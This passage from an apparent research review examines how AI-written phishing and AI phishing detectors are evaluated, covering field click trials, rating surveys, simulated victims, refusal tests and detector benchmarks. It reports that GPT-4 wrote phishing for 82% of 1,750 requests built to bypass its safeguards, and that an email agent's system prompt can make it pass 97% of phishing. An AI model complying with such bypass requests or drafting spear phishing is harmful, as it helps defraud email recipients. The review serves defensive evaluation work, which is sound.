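The recipients of the 54% email had volunteered and expected targeted marketing, while the staff in Braunschweig had orders to delete suspicious mail. The studies also differ in whether the emails came from strangers or seemed to come from the recipient's boss, and in whether rates are calculated from emails sent or emails delivered. Individuals also differ persistently. Among the American university staff who entered data in October and then had to take training, 15% entered data again in November, more than twice the overall rate.

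Results vary just as much between organisations when no language model is involved. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 68,743 simulated phishing emails from 96 campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Rates of clicking and entering data varied so widely between organisations that the team concluded that findings from one or two employers do not generalise. Manufacturing firms did better than service firms, and finance and administration staff did better than sales and marketing staff. Many people fell for emails with a limited-time offer, but few fell for warnings about a compromised account.

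These were commercial exercises, and the content of each email was agreed with the client, so some of the difference between sectors may come from differences in the emails their firms received. This is another reason not to treat a raw click rate as a measure of the workforce or of the email's author.

Data from Galiopoulos and colleagues show that an average can be badly misleading even within one organisation, because whether GPT-4 seems to help or hurt depends on the comparison months. In November, 16.7% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails. This was nearly twice the 9.0% rate across the ten months of human-written emails, but more than a third below October's rate of 26.6%. The human-written emails did best in October, when they used requests from supervisors and human resources, and worst in August, when pretexts about passwords and payment details drew clicks from only 2.3% of recipients.

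### Personalisation and authorship

Ratios between groups within a single experiment are more trustworthy than comparisons of rates across experiments, because anything that affects both groups equally, such as a cautious workforce or a recent warning, largely cancels out. These ratios also let researchers separate the effect of personalising an email from the effect of who wrote it.

| Comparison | Study | Ratio of click rates | 95% interval | What else differed |
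|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalisation** | | | | |
| Spear phishing by models / generic by GPT-4o | Czybik and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.96–2.4 | Pretext, sender, model |
| Spear phishing by models / generic by people | Czybik and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.2–3.5 | Pretext, sender, author |
| Spear phishing by an expert / generic by people | Czybik and colleagues | 4.9 | 2.6–9.1 | Pretext, sender |
| First name / "Hi Team", both by GPT-4 | Galiopoulos and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.71–0.86 | Very little |
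| **Authorship** | | | | |
| Generic by GPT-4o / generic by people | Czybik and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.7–1.3 | Pretext |
| Spear phishing by models / by an expert | Czybik and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.30–0.62 | Very little, but only one expert |
| GPT-4 / people, email from supervisor | Galiopoulos and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.57–0.65 | Pretext, month |

Personalisation made phishing emails more effective in most of the table rows that test it, and Braun and colleagues likewise found that spear phishing drew more interaction than generic emails across their 36 organisations. The size of the effect depends on how well the writer uses the information. At Braunschweig, an expert gained far more from the same few web pages than the small models did. In the American experiment, inserting a first name made the emails less effective.

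None of the rows on authorship shows an advantage for the model. Authorship made no detectable difference for generic emails, which is plausible because a competent person can write a good password notice in a few minutes and reuse it indefinitely. In spear phishing, the expert clearly outperformed the small models. The supervisor emails can't show whether the human or the model wrote better ones, because one version asked for photos and the other asked for party ideas.

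The models still helped the attacker. Without a model, an attacker could send the human-written generic email to all 3,177 people in Braunschweig and, at its click rate of 4.9%, expect about 157 clicks. The small models' emails got 330. Expert-written emails, at a click rate of 24.2%, would have got about 770, but writing them at seven minutes each would have taken 370 hours. Measuring uplift therefore means comparing a model's personalised emails with whatever the attacker would otherwise have had time to send. That is usually a generic email in a large campaign, though it may well be an expert's when there are only a handful of valuable targets.

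The factor of 2.1 in clicks can't apply to a group where half the people already click, because the click rate would exceed 100%. It also doesn't show that stolen passwords would rise by the same factor, because the conversion rate from clicks to stolen passwords varied widely between pretexts.

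## Tests that send nothing to real targets

Field experiments are slow to arrange. The one in Braunschweig needed a staff council's consent. Sending people highly personal deceptive emails is also hard to justify ethically. Researchers and AI developers often use substitutes that deliver no email. They ask people to rate messages, have a language model play the victim or another model score how persuasive a message is, or count how often a model refuses to write a phishing message. Because nobody in these tests clicks on a message they believe to be real, the results are useful only to the extent that they predict how people would respond to real phishing emails.

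### Strangers rating other people's mail

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared model-written spear phishing with real phishing from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which collects reported attacks. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. The researchers chose 35 of these emails and 35 from the archive. Both sets covered the same seven types of deception, such as impersonation and romantic lures.

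Seventy people in the US, recruited through a paid survey platform, each rated screenshots of five emails. Three were phishing emails, either all model-written or all from the archive, and two were legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, whose internal mail is public. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the model-written phishing averaged 2.75 and the archive phishing 4.44. People who saw the model-written phishing gave the legitimate emails an average of 3.11, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious than real office mail. That difference may be due to chance because the group had only 35 people, but the gap between the two kinds of phishing is not due to chance.

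The archive is too weak a baseline for that gap to measure uplift. It contains emails that somebody recognised and reported, so the most convincing phishing is probably missing. The team used language models to select spear phishing from the archive, but when models then scored the selected emails for personalisation, only 8.6% passed, so most of the comparison emails were probably generic. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the social media context rather than to fluent writing, and a person with the same Instagram posts could have used that context too.

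The raters were also not the people the emails targeted. A typical email contained only one or two facts about its target, and most of the other people, places and organisations in it were invented. The target could often tell that a friend mentioned in the email doesn't exist, which a stranger can't. The paper therefore presents its ratings as the view of a neutral reader, not as a measure of real attack success.

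### Employees rating phishing about their own jobs

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Engineered Persuasion* by showing people messages about themselves. The team, which also ran the earlier text-message study with GPT-4 and students, asked 180 US workers for their employer, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew every email was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

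| Information in the email | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| + name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| + responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| + coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Across the 1,436 ratings, only the most detailed emails clearly drew more intended clicks than the least detailed ones. The odds of an intended click were 2.3 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 3.4).

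The mention of a coworker may account for much of this. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender referred to the participant's coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they said they would click on only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than for emails that mentioned just the employer. But GPT-4o chose the senders, so the two groups of emails may also have differed in other ways.

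Incorrect details made emails less convincing. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't use any, and a third of all comments about personal details were negative. This may help explain why emails based on longer profiles, which were more likely to contain errors, drew fewer clicks in Braunschweig.

The published figures also imply that participants would have reported about 25% of the least detailed emails but only 16% of the most detailed ones. If employees behave the same way at work, security teams would learn later about attacks with the most personal detail, and an experiment that counts only clicks would not measure this effect.

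Francia and colleagues caution that their survey may not estimate how people behave in their own inboxes, and their results support this concern. Participants said they would click on 32% of the emails that mentioned only their employer, even though they knew these were phishing, while the generic emails in Braunschweig had click rates of about 4%. Some participants may have answered how believable the email was rather than what they would do. The survey also didn't let participants choose to ignore an email, which is probably what many people do with mail from strangers.

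### Do ratings predict clicks?

Ratings could still be useful if they rank emails correctly, even if the percentages are far too high. There is little evidence on whether they do for model-written phishing. Francia and colleagues point to the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, which compares laboratory suspicion ratings with field results, but they note that it treats the two as distinct measures.

Properly checking whether ratings predict clicks would require many emails with known click rates and raters who don't know those rates. The four groups in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues would not be enough, because almost any rater would put the recycled spam last, and the other three groups had nearly the same click rate. Even with 20 emails, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation from 0.07 to 0.77. Companies that run phishing simulations have much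 larger collections. The 96 campaigns that Braun and colleagues analysed would be a good place to start, if researchers compare emails sent within the same organisation.

Ratings that predict clicks might not predict stolen passwords, because of the two supervisor emails at the American university, the one that drew more clicks drew less data entry.

### Models as judges and victims

Human raters can't read tens of thousands of emails, so Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models score all 17,916 that their system produced. Three models decided by majority vote which of eight features each email had, such as a credible sender or a clear request, and no model judged its own emails. Two people checked 150 of the emails and agreed with the models on 1,173 of 1,200 decisions, or 97.75%.

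This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges answered "yes" about 90% of the time, and a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 90%. Where the human annotators answered "no", the judges wrongly answered "yes" about one time in eight. The check also tested only whether the judges could recognise the features, not whether the features make people click. And the judges rated 99.7% of GPT-4's emails as persuasive, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

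Simulated victims can also respond to an attacker over a whole conversation. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) says they are appealing because experiments with people are expensive, slow and limited to a few scenarios. It describes earlier work that added personality traits to GPT-4's instructions to imitate human reactions to phishing. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes two more systems. SE-VSim gives its simulated victims different personalities to see which are more susceptible. Bot Wars uses models to keep phone scammers talking. Its developers compared 3,200 artificial dialogues with 179 hours of human scam-baiting, in which people pretend to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time. That comparison suits the system's purpose, but it can't show whether simulated victims give in as often as real ones.

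*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter outcome. Its simulator, PhishSim, counts a compromise only if the victim takes a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a malicious site. This is closer to what an attacker wants than a persuasiveness score, but the victim is still a model with no real account to lose. Running the simulation a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of how that model behaves, but can't show how people would behave. Unusually, the test also includes a defender, a program that scores the risk of a conversation in progress. It detected phishing conversations better than an existing real-time method, but the comparison used only simulated attacks.

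### What developers report before a release

Meta's CyberSecEval 3 (2024), a set of security tests for language models, includes a spear-phishing test in which one model plays the victim and another judges how persuasive the attacker is. Developers now describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists no test devoted to phishing. The closest is a simulated influence campaign, in which the model runs fake social media accounts over several weeks and other Claude models play the people it is trying to influence. A variant with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the test's two scenarios. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum and because success with simulated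 people doesn't show that real people would respond the same way. The second reason also applies to tests with simulated phishing victims.

Developers also measure how models respond to harmful requests in general. Anthropic's test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The new model gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), and to 99.5% with the one from Anthropic's chat app. It refused 0% of benign requests without the prompt and 0.34% with it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a similar test, in which another model graded the answers to thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent. Neither overall rate shows how often the model refuses to write phishing emails.

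OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often responses comply with company policy in deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. It also states that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when users ask it to commit fraud while it works as an agent. This result concerns the model's willingness to help and doesn't show how many people its emails would deceive.

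Developers may prefer tests that send nothing to real targets because persuasion is hard to measure. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion and manipulation risks are difficult to evaluate before release.

### What a refusal count measures

A phishing email can have exactly the same text as an honest one. One of the pump maker's real suppliers might well send the same invoice notice as the attacker. The attacker's version is fraudulent because of its sender and link, which the attacker can add later. A model asked for such a notice, with no sign of its purpose, has no good reason to refuse. Tests with openly criminal requests therefore measure how a model responds to attackers who reveal what they are doing.

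Refusal rates also depend heavily on who writes the requests. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 1,750 requests designed to get past its safeguards, and it wrote the phishing email for 82% of them. WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests for harmful content, flagged 19% of the same requests with its default settings and 96% after the researchers added a policy describing this kind of attack. These figures cover only malicious requests, so they don't show how often the added policy would block a recruiter mentioning a candidate's public posts or a security team preparing a phishing exercise.

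Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't measure uplift. An attacker who gets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model, like those used in Braunschweig. One successful request can also produce a template for thousands of generic emails. If a developer raises a model's refusal rate from 90% to 99%, the model fulfils a tenth as many test requests, but the number of phishing emails in circulation may hardly change.

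### Screening between field trials

Developers usually want to know how a new model compares with the previous one, and they can test this by giving both the same instructions. Adding a control group without a model would take longer and cost more, because people would have to write the messages. But researchers could have people write those messages once from a fixed set of facts, as the students did in the earlier text-message study, and reuse them whenever they test a new model.

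Adding a defender is harder because company mail systems check the sending server and the links as well as the text, and a text-only test has neither. A language model could still judge the text, but that would test only part of the defence.

These methods are best suited to deciding which models or types of message to test in the field. They are cheap. The 70 raters who compared Instagram-based phishing with the APWG archive received $5 each, or $350 in total, and the 180 workers received $900. Evaluators could mix each new model's emails with the stored human-written ones and with emails whose click rates are known. If raters no longer put the emails with known click rates in the right order, or give nearly everything the top score, the screen has stopped working. If it still works and the new model's emails do clearly better than the previous model's, a field trial is worth running.

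This kind of screen can't detect a model that writes no better than the last one but needs less human help, an improvement that may matter more to attackers than better writing. It can also underrate an email that would deceive people in a real inbox. Field trials should include some emails that the raters found unconvincing, because otherwise nobody would discover those mistakes.

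## Laboratory tests of AI phishing detectors

In a laboratory test, researchers give a detector emails that they already know to be phishing or legitimate and count its mistakes. The test needs no recipients, is cheap and easy to repeat, and can measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. But these rates apply only to the emails tested, which may have little in common with the mail a company receives.

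### Two models and 381 emails

Alongside their click experiment, Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise phishing. In a pilot, five models each read 20 emails. The models caught more phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked about its intention. Heiding and colleagues conclude that asking about suspicion caused no extra false alarms, but they also report that Mistral's model wrongly flagged many legitimate emails when asked this way. The pilot included only five legitimate emails, too few to establish whether asking about suspicion increases false alarms.

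For the main test, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender address, subject and text of 381 emails. Each model estimated, as a percentage, how likely each email was to be suspicious, and the team treated emails rated 50% or higher as flagged.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, for the study's volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
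| Model-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on which model wrote them |
| Everyday phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Expert-written spear phishing | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%). GPT-4o's percentages imply that it flagged about 96 (26%). Both were leading models from the same year answering the same question, so Claude's result doesn't generalize to language models as a whole.

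GPT-4o's poor result is partly due to the 50% cut-off. Its average score was 22 for legitimate emails and between 24 and 50 for the groups of model-written phishing emails, so a lower cut-off would have caught more phishing but caused more false alarms. Even then, GPT-4o would probably have had trouble telling legitimate emails from the ones Claude wrote for invented people, which averaged 24. Claude's average scores were much further apart, at 15 for legitimate emails and 76 to 84 for the phishing groups.

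Claude's 97.25% detection rate also depends heavily on the mix of emails. Models wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails from the same long set of instructions, so the test repeated one style of attack many times. All ten emails Claude missed were everyday phishing, the kind most companies probably receive most often. If everyday phishing made up 90% of a company's phishing mail, Claude's detection rate would be about 83%.

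When the researchers asked Claude why it classed an email as suspicious, it often mentioned the sender's address. They had sent the phishing emails from domains bought for the experiment, so the addresses didn't match the claimed senders. An email sent from a hijacked mailbox, like the one at the pump maker, has no such mismatch, so the test can't show how well Claude would detect lateral phishing.

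The claim of zero false alarms is the weakest part of the result, because it rests on 18 emails from the researchers' own inboxes. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 18 correctly, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15% (the one-sided 95% bound). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is too unbalanced to support general claims about email classification.

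### How many flagged emails are phishing?

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day and 1% of them are phishing, roughly the industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues cite. A detector with a 97% detection rate flags 970 of the 1,000 phishing emails. How useful its flags are depends on how many of the 99,000 legitimate emails it also flags.

| False alarm rate | Phishing flagged | Legitimate mail flagged | Share of flagged mail that is phishing |
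|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 99 | 91% |
| 1% | 970 | 990 | 49% |
| 15% | 970 | 14,850 | 6% |

All three false alarm rates are compatible with Claude's result on 18 emails. At the lowest rate, a company could delete flagged mail automatically and lose about a hundred legitimate messages a day. At the highest rate, staff would have to check the flagged mail, and at 30 seconds per message the false alarms alone would take 124 hours of work a day. The model's fee of under a cent per email would be small in comparison.

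When a company adds a language model behind its existing filter, phishing makes up a smaller share of the emails the model checks. If the filter has already removed 900 of the 1,000 phishing emails, a model with the same 97% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 97 phishing emails and 990 legitimate ones. Only 9% of its flags would be correct, instead of 49% without the first filter. The detection rate would probably fall too, because phishing emails that get past the first filter tend to be harder to recognise.

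### Ten detectors on human-written and model-written phishing

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons as part of their review. They tested five detectors from academic research and five they call industrial on public collections from the past three years, without retraining any of them. The industrial detectors are tools that anyone can install, such as the open-source spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd, and don't include the large mail providers' filters.

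Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of mistake in one number. With TP for phishing flagged, FN for phishing missed, FP for legitimate mail flagged and TN for legitimate mail let through, it is:

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))**

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. When phishing is rare, a detector that flags nothing scores high on accuracy but 0 on MCC. MCC still depends on the share of emails that are phishing. A detector with a 97% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.96 if half the emails are phishing and 0.69 if only 1% are.

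Nine of the ten detectors had a lower Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on model-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, an industrial tool called Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but scored poorly on both. Chen and colleagues warn that the human-written and model-written emails came from different collections, so authorship may not be the reason for the drop. The collections could also differ in topics, formatting, labelling errors and the share of emails that are phishing. A difference in that share changes the MCC by itself.

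A more controlled comparison used the same instructions and procedure throughout and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. The table shows the scores for four of the six models.

| Detector | GPT-5.4 | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Academic** | | | | |
| XGBoost | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| PiMRef | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
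| ScamLLM | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SecureNet | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| **Industrial** | | | | |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rspamd | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SpamScanner | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Neither the academic nor the industrial detectors are consistently better. On GPT-5.4's emails the academic detectors average 0.33 and the industrial ones 0.21, but on DeepSeek's the averages are 0.15 and 0.21. Scores differ much more within each group than between the two. Rspamd's zeros probably mean that it gave every email in those sets the same verdict. In normal use, Rspamd and SpamAssassin also rely on information about the sending server. A test of message text largely removes that information, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a working installation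 performs.

Detectors with the same MCC can also fail in different ways. On DeepSeek's emails, XGBoost and SecureNet both have an MCC of 0.20, but XGBoost caught 87.8% of the phishing and SecureNet only 7.4%. If half the emails in that set were phishing, these figures imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged about 70% of legitimate mail, while SecureNet almost never flagged any. XGBoost would therefore be too disruptive for a company to keep running, while SecureNet would cause little disruption.

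In another controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues had 1,600 phishing messages each reworded in three ways. The detectors' verdicts changed significantly with the rewording. A detector's score on one generator or style of rewriting is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

The detector T5-Phishing has performed very differently in different tests. Bethany and colleagues built it after running phishing exercises at an American university for eleven months. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues credit it with a 98.96% success rate in identifying model-written phishing. Their summary gives neither the test set nor a false alarm rate, so the detector could be excellent or could be flagging nearly every email. In the benchmark, the released version scored between −0.15 and 0.41 across the six models.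 A score below zero means that reversing its verdicts would give better results. The two results use different measures, but a detector that worked almost perfectly on new mail would not score close to zero.

### One model, many sets of instructions

Some companies now let language models act on email as well as read it. These agents may open links or reply without asking anyone, so their judgment about a message replaces the employee's. The company sets an agent's role and priorities in a system prompt.

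*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much a model's system prompt affects its phishing detection. Eleven models each received 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under ten different system prompts, and decided whether to go ahead with the links in each email or block them. This produced 220,000 decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they put efficiency first. The efficiency-first instructions gave it the role of an executive assistant with orders to avoid delays, which a company might plausibly choose without thinking about phishing. With the security-first instructions, it also blocked about 83% of the legitimate emails, so it barely distinguished them from phishing.

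Six of the ten sets described ordinary roles such as these. Litvak wrote others to improve detection, mainly by telling the model to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain.

| Model | Ordinary instructions: detection / false alarms | Best tuned instructions: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% / 15% | 94% / 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% / 11% | 96% / 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% / 25% | 97% / 5% |
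| GPT-5.2 | 95% / 52% | 93% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 70% | 90% / 5% |

The first column of results averages over the six ordinary roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 70% of legitimate mail on average, though it is newer than the model that raised no false alarms in Heiding's test. The emails and the question differed, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse, but the contrast does show that 18 verdicts without a false alarm are weak evidence of how a model will behave in another setting.

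Tuned instructions helped the weak detectors most. In the strong ones, they mainly reduced false alarms, and detection fell slightly, perhaps because the models relied on comparing domains and neglected other clues. Litvak chose the best tuned instructions for each model based on results from these same emails, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse on new emails.

The detectors would certainly do worse on different kinds of mail. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the sender's domain matched the link's, but colleagues often share documents hosted elsewhere. On 100 extra legitimate emails without a match, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 89%. If one legitimate email in ten were like that, GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate would rise from about 4% to about 11%. Its detection rate fell from 94% to 30% on 73 phishing emails in which the domains matched.

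Litvak's scoring heavily penalises false alarm rates above 10%, and only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions scored well. In the company with 100,000 emails a day, even Grok, which had the best score, would flag 967 phishing emails and about 4,950 legitimate ones, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

### Checking the website behind the link

A defence can also examine the page that a link opens. A correct warning at this stage comes after the click, so it lowers the conversion rate rather than the number of messages delivered.

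Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, collected 19,131 phishing sites that imitated well-known brands in 2024 and 243 legitimate sites. They gave language models each site's address, a screenshot and the page's code. The baselines were Phishpedia and PhishIntention, two older systems that look for a brand's logo and check whether the site's address belongs to that brand.

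| Detector | Phishing sites flagged | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama | 70.1% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| Phishpedia, with extra brands | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention, with extra brands | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The two commercial models caught more than twice as many phishing sites as the older systems, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This is partly because the older systems need certain features, while a language model can use whatever is on the page. PhishIntention, for example, looks for both a logo and a login form, and only 46.5% of the phishing sites had both.

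GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate depends on what the browser does when the model is uncertain about a site. If the browser lets those sites through, GPT-4.1 catches 93.9% of phishing and blocks 2.9% of legitimate sites. If the browser blocks them, GPT-4.1 catches 99.0% of phishing but blocks 25.1% of legitimate sites. Under the stricter policy, Gemini catches 97.2% and blocks 10.7%, which makes it easier to use than GPT-4.1 despite its higher headline false-alarm rate.

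There were also only 243 legitimate sites, and they belonged to brands in the comparison. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged seven of them, so its true rate of false alarms on such sites could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.8%. The rate could be quite different for a small company's login page, since the model may have no information about that company. Ji and Kim found that requests for data and apparent mismatches between brand and web address caused most false alarms, and an unfamiliar supplier's portal can easily have both.

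The phishing sample also leaves out the third of reported sites that were unreachable when the researchers' program visited them, so it probably underrepresents sites that disappear quickly. GPT-4.1 took about five seconds per page, compared with a little over one second for the older systems. A user with a password ready to paste may enter it before GPT-4.1 finishes checking the page.

### Old emails and silent attackers

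Researchers can get recent phishing emails more easily than recent legitimate ones, because victims and security companies share phishing but hardly anyone publishes their own inbox. Many studies therefore still use legitimate emails from Enron, which collapsed in 2001.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) uses legitimate mail from 1997 to 2002. Its training set uses phishing from 2005 to 2014, and its final test adds phishing from 2015 to 2024. The team deliberately tested on later emails than it trained on, which is good practice. But every phishing email is newer than every legitimate one, so a detector could separate them by vocabulary unrelated to fraud, such as the name of a service that didn't exist in 2002.

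The best figures published for the final test are 94.26% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.39%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged emails that are phishing. If both figures describe the same detector, they imply it caught about 93% of the phishing and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail. A detector that flagged nothing would have been 83% accurate on the same emails.

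Old public emails create a second problem when testing language models, because the models may have been trained on them. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, noticed that models sometimes recognised Enron messages that mentioned the company or its products. A model that recognises the source can label the email legitimate without assessing its content. The team replaced messages that contained obvious clues, but a model can also memorise a message without its output revealing this.

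GPT-4o-mini reached 97% accuracy on 100 emails from Enron and two older public collections. In Litvak's test, which used newly generated emails, the same model caught an average of 33% of phishing under ordinary instructions. Memorization of the older emails is one possible reason for the difference, but the instructions and the difficulty of the emails also differed. Heiding and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain Claude's success, because it did worst on the group that included emails from 2007. This argument is convincing for the newly written phishing, but Claude's 81% on everyday phishing might still have been lower without familiar emails.

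Newly generated emails avoid this problem, but they can let a detector do well by recognising a model's style. This was possible in Heiding's test, where models wrote most of the phishing and the legitimate mail came from ordinary inboxes. A detector that relied on style could wrongly flag every employee who drafts email with a chatbot. Claude was less accurate at spotting AI authorship than at spotting suspicious emails, so style probably wasn't its main clue, but a test would need to include model-written legitimate mail to rule that out. Chen and colleagues included such mail in their test. They found that persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority distinguished human-written phishing from legitimate mail, but hardly distinguished model-written phishing from model-written legitimate mail.

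Litvak used model-written mail for both the phishing and the legitimate emails, but a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all of it. The rules for the legitimate emails excluded urgent language and requests to verify an account. Real legitimate mail often contains both, so the test probably understates false alarms. Eskandarian and colleagues handled the choice of generator better. They trained detectors on human-written phishing and tested them on model-written phishing, and also did the reverse, which shows whether a detector works only on the kind of author it was trained on.

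Most tests also omit information that a working mail filter has. Eilertsen and colleagues used only the subject and text, and Heiding and colleagues added the sender's address. Neither gave the models a history of who usually writes to whom or the headers that record a message's route. This information could improve detection of a stranger posing as the pump maker's supplier, but it could worsen detection when the message comes from the supplier's real, hijacked account, because years of honest correspondence would make the message look legitimate. Laboratory results for text alone may therefore understate or overstate how well a company's whole filter performs.

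The models in these tests are also getting old. Heiding's detectors date from 2024, Ji and Kim's commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and Litvak's newest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025. Chen and colleagues include phishing written by a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, but tested it against existing detectors. A current model might well detect more, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o in 2024 is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

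Finally, tests on a fixed collection of emails leave out how attackers adapt. A real attacker can notice which messages get no clicks and change the next batch. Kulal and colleagues partly simulate this with software that alters words to fool a classifier, but a person can also change the whole story, the sender or the channel. A detector that catches 97% of a fixed collection may therefore catch far fewer emails after an attacker has made several rounds of changes.

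## AI defences in daily use at companies

A company's defences act on different factors of the product. The mail filter reduces the share of messages delivered, training is supposed to reduce clicks, login controls lower the conversion rate, and security analysts try to contain the attacks that get through. Companies already use AI in mail filters and to help analysts, but most of the published results come from the firms that sell it.

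### One flagged email out of 3,949

The Braunschweig filter flagged one of 3,949 emails, which would be a detection rate of 0.03%, but the university had exempted the study's mail server from filtering. Czybik and colleagues describe no separate test without this exemption, and 3,949 doesn't match the size of any group in the experiment. If the exemption was active, the result shows only that the exemption worked.

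Even without an exemption, the test would have been unusual. The links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that checks where links lead would have found nothing malicious. But thousands of emails came from about a dozen invented senders, and Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the sender names could have given the campaign away. Hundreds of emails from the same unknown academic give a filter better evidence than the text of any single email.

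*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an accidental test of email filtering at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. The hospital system normally exempted its simulated phishing emails from filtering. In each of two months, the exemption failed for one group of about a thousand employees, and Microsoft's Office 365 quarantined nearly all of their test emails. The emails came from a commercial training platform whose domains and templates Microsoft may already have known, so the result doesn't show how often the filter would catch new, personalised phishing.

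### What a 99.9% block rate leaves out

Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure covers both rare targeted messages and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Barracuda Networks, a security company cited by Czybik and colleagues, estimates that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. With that mix, a filter that stopped all generic phishing but missed every spear-phishing email would still block 99.9% of phishing, and its block rate would be higher if ordinary spam were included. Google's figure could therefore be true whatever share of spear phishing Gmail catches, and Google gives no false alarm rate with it.

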